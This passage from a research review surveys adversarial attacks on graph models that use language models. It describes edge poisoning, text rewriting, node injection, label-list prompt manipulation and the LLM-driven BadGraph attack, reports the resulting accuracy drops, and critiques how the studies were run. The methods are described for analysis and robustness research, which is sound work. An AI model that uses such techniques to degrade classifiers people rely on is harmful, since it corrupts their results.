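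LLaGA has a weakness that an attacker who works only on a GCN would not find. It arranges each node's neighbours in a tree of fixed shape and fills any gaps with placeholders. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack that puts malicious nodes into those gaps. When the attacker acted after training, LLaGA's accuracy on Cora fell to between 30% and 42%, depending on the version of the attack. On PubMed it stayed between 76% and 85%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Nettack.

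In the prompt attacks, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues shuffled the list of possible labels or added labels from related or unrelated datasets. On a graph of Amazon computer products, putting unrelated labels at the front of the list reduced GraphPrompter's accuracy from 78.3% to 20.9%. Putting the same number at the end reduced it only to 69.3%. LLaGA still had 77.7% accuracy with the unrelated labels at the front. On ogbn-products, unrelated labels at the front reduced GraphPrompter's accuracy to 34.2%, a larger drop than either text attack caused.

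This attack seems unlikely in practice, because the company running the system normally writes the prompt, and anyone else able to edit it could do more harm than adding a few labels. The result is still useful as a reliability test, because it shows that a harmless-looking change by the operator can ruin a model's performance. The changes were random, so a deliberate search for the worst list might do more damage.

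Training on altered examples helped against some attacks. GraphPrompter's accuracy with shuffled labels rose from 57.8% to 76.3% on the same Amazon graph, and LLaGA's accuracy on Cora under TextHoaxer rose from 46.7% to 67.9%. Adversarial training was less successful against edge attacks. LLaGA's accuracy under Nettack fell from 50.0% to 36.5% after training with PGD, which altered the model's graph embeddings rather than edges.

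### Poisoning a GNN that uses a language model

In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) studied language models as encoders. They combined eight encoders with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) to make 24 models. The encoders included large language models and smaller ones such as E5-Large. In two cases, GPT-3.5 first wrote explanations or key phrases, which a smaller model then encoded. Their baseline used traditional features such as word counts.

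The graphs were poisoned with six edge attacks, including Nettack and Metattack, and three text attacks, which changed letters, words and whole sentences respectively. The attackers had the data but didn't know the model.

The language models usually improved robustness, though the size of the improvement varied a lot. When Metattack could change 20% of the edges in PubMed, a GCN with traditional features kept 74.1% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for a GCN using TAPE, one of the encoders based on GPT-3.5. On Cora, Nettack changed five edges per target and reduced a GCN's accuracy by 32.0% of its original value with traditional features, 31.9% with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and 20.6% with the best encoder.

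Ma and colleagues also conclude that text attacks are substantially less effective than edge attacks. They cite the baseline's largest relative drops in accuracy, which were 7.9% under text attacks and 15.5% under Metattack. The next table shows the relative drop in accuracy (%) under Metattack at 20% of the edges and under MAYA, the sentence-level attack, which was the strongest of the three text attacks. Tape-arxiv23 is a citation graph of computer science papers from 2023 onwards.

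| Features and GNN | PubMed, Metattack | PubMed, MAYA | Tape-arxiv23, Metattack | Tape-arxiv23, MAYA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, GCN | 14.0 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| Traditional, GraphSAGE | 6.1 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| E5-Large, GCN | 9.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| E5-Large, GraphSAGE | 0.2 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 5.8 |

The conclusion holds for traditional features but not for every model with a good encoder. For GraphSAGE with E5-Large, the text attack did far more damage than Metattack on both graphs. Ma and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE resists edge attacks because it keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours. That would also explain why changes to the text affect it more.

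The two budgets were not equivalent either. MAYA could rewrite only the texts of the training nodes, which made up 10% of each graph, and the test texts stayed clean. The text attacks were also designed to fool a language model on one text at a time, so an attack designed to find the rewrites that most damage a GNN trained on them might do better.

Combining attacks usually increased the damage. On PubMed, a GCN with E5-Large had a clean accuracy of about 93.1%. Metattack alone reduced it to 84.7%, MAYA alone to 88.7%, and both together to 77.1%. The combined loss of 16 points is larger than the sum of the separate losses, so a benchmark that tests attacks on edges and text only separately can underestimate the damage.

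### Changing edges and text in the same direction

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BadGraph, an attack designed to work on both kinds of model. A language model chooses one of the target paper's links to remove and an unrelated paper to link it to. It then rewrites the target's title to fit the unrelated paper's topic, so that the false link and the new title both push the model under attack toward the same wrong answer. The attacker acts after training and doesn't know the model.

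The table shows accuracy (%) for a GCN with SBERT, a language-model encoder, and for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that classifies nodes from a prompt.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Text only | Edges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 87.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| Cora, DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 25.6 | 67.0 | 17.0 |
| ogbn-products (part), GCN | 87.3 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 77.6 |
| ogbn-products (part), DeepSeek-V3 | 77.1 | 60.2 | 75.2 | 55.8 |

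As expected, text changes reduced the language model's accuracy much more than edge changes did, while the GCN lost slightly more accuracy to edge changes than to text changes. The attack that changed both was the strongest in every row.

But many of these new predictions may be correct. Chen and colleagues used only titles as the text for papers, and the attack rewrites each title to match another category. If "Error bounds for noisy examples" becomes "Genetic programming for noisy examples", a person who sees only the title would probably assign it a different topic too. The attack keeps some of the original words, but that doesn't preserve the meaning. A fair test would ask people to classify the altered titles and count only those whose topic stayed the same.

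Chen and colleagues' evidence that the attack is hard to notice has a similar gap. They report that average homophily in ogbn-arxiv hardly changed when they attacked up to 1,500 nodes. Since the graph has 169,343 nodes, the average would barely change even if the attack were obvious at every attacked node.

The comparison with older attacks also favours BadGraph, because most of them could change only edges. With edge changes alone, BadGraph reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 78.1%, while FLIP, a simple rule that links nodes to others with more links, reduced it to 77.3%. The language model therefore helped mainly by changing the text rather than by choosing better edges.

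### ZeroGAR

The newest benchmark, *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests 13 models on six graphs that they were not trained on. The attacks change edges, rewrite texts and inject nodes. The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy (%).

| Type of model | Edges | Text | Injected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-based | 18.4 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| Language model with the graph described in words | 3.1 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
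| Language model with graph tokens | 2.5 | 20.3 | 7.0 |

The pattern agrees with Chen and colleagues' results, but some of it may come from how the attacks were made. Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed the edge changes on a GCN, which is more similar to the GNN-based models than to the others, and used a language model to write the new texts.

The averages also include large percentage changes for models that were already inaccurate before the attack. On Instagram, a graph with only two classes, LLaGA's accuracy was 21.3% before the attack and 34.9% after the strongest edge attack. Both are worse than random guessing, but the change enters the average as a 63% improvement. On a graph of children's books, one GNN-based model fell from 0.27% accuracy to 0.12% after node injection, which counts as a 56% drop.

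The average for text attacks makes them look weaker than they were, because the edge attack could alter the links of every test node while the text attack rewrote only 10%, 20% or 40% of the test texts. On Cora, the relative drops for Llama 3.1-8B at these three budgets were 8.4%, 18.8% and 38.8%. Drops of about this size would occur if rewriting a correctly classified paper nearly always caused the model to misclassify it. Such a high success rate is another reason to check whether the new texts still describe the same topic. The attack was meant to keep their length and fluency similar, but this doesn't guarantee that the topic stays the same.

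### Which results can be compared?

The four main studies differ in almost every part of the threat model.

| Study | Role of the language model | Timing | Datasets | Budget | Adapted to the model under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | classifier | evasion | 6 citation and product graphs | small wording changes; limited edges; altered label lists | text attacks only, through queries |
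| Ma and colleagues | encoder | poisoning | Cora, PubMed, parts of ogbn-products and Tape-arxiv23 | 1–5 edges per target or 5–40% of all edges; training texts | no |
| Chen and colleagues | both | evasion | Cora, ogbn-arxiv, part of ogbn-products | 2 edges and 1 rewritten text per target | no |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | both | evasion | 6 test graphs | 1–30 edges per target; 10–40% of test texts; 30–3,000 new nodes | no |

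A model's clean accuracy on the same dataset can differ widely between studies that train it on different data. LLaGA's clean accuracy on Cora is 87.8% in TrustGLM, which trained it on Cora, and 14.8% in ZeroGAR, which trained it on ogbn-arxiv. Subtracting one study's accuracy under attack from the other's would therefore be meaningless.

Comparisons are safer within one study than across studies, provided they involve the same kind of attack. Results from different studies support only a broad comparison, in which models that classify from a prompt depend mainly on the node's own text and GNNs depend more on its links. No study gives a worst case for either, since none ran a full adaptive attack on each model.

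### Have the language models already read the test papers?

Language models learn from public text that probably includes many of the papers in Cora and PubMed. That text may also include the papers' topic labels, for example in a published copy of the dataset. A model could then recall the correct label however the attacker changed the links, much like the GNNs that memorised labels for the test nodes. This leakage could also make text attacks look stronger than they are, because a model may no longer recognise a paper after the attacker has rewritten it.

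Ma and colleagues included Tape-arxiv23 for this reason. All of its papers came out after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended. When encoders were ranked by relative drop in accuracy, traditional features placed better against the language models on this graph than on the three older ones. This suggests that leakage may have helped the language models on the older graphs, but they still had a clear advantage on the new one. When Metattack altered 20% of the edges, a GCN kept 70.0% accuracy with E5-Large and 51.0% with traditional features.

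In a second test, Ma and colleagues deliberately leaked answers by fine-tuning E5-Large on data of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from the test set. More leakage raised accuracy under attack, but the relative drop in accuracy stayed about the same. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the language model's features rather than from leaked answers.

This is good evidence about E5-Large, which has only about 300 million parameters and served as an encoder. It is weaker evidence about a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), that classifies papers directly and may have memorized some of them.

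ZeroGAR defines an unseen graph as one that shares no nodes or classes with the graphs used for training, but this doesn't exclude graphs whose text was in the language model's pretraining data. One of its test graphs, WikiCS, consists of Wikipedia articles, which are in the training data of nearly every large language model. The 2023 papers in Tape-arxiv23 may also be in the training data of any language model released since.
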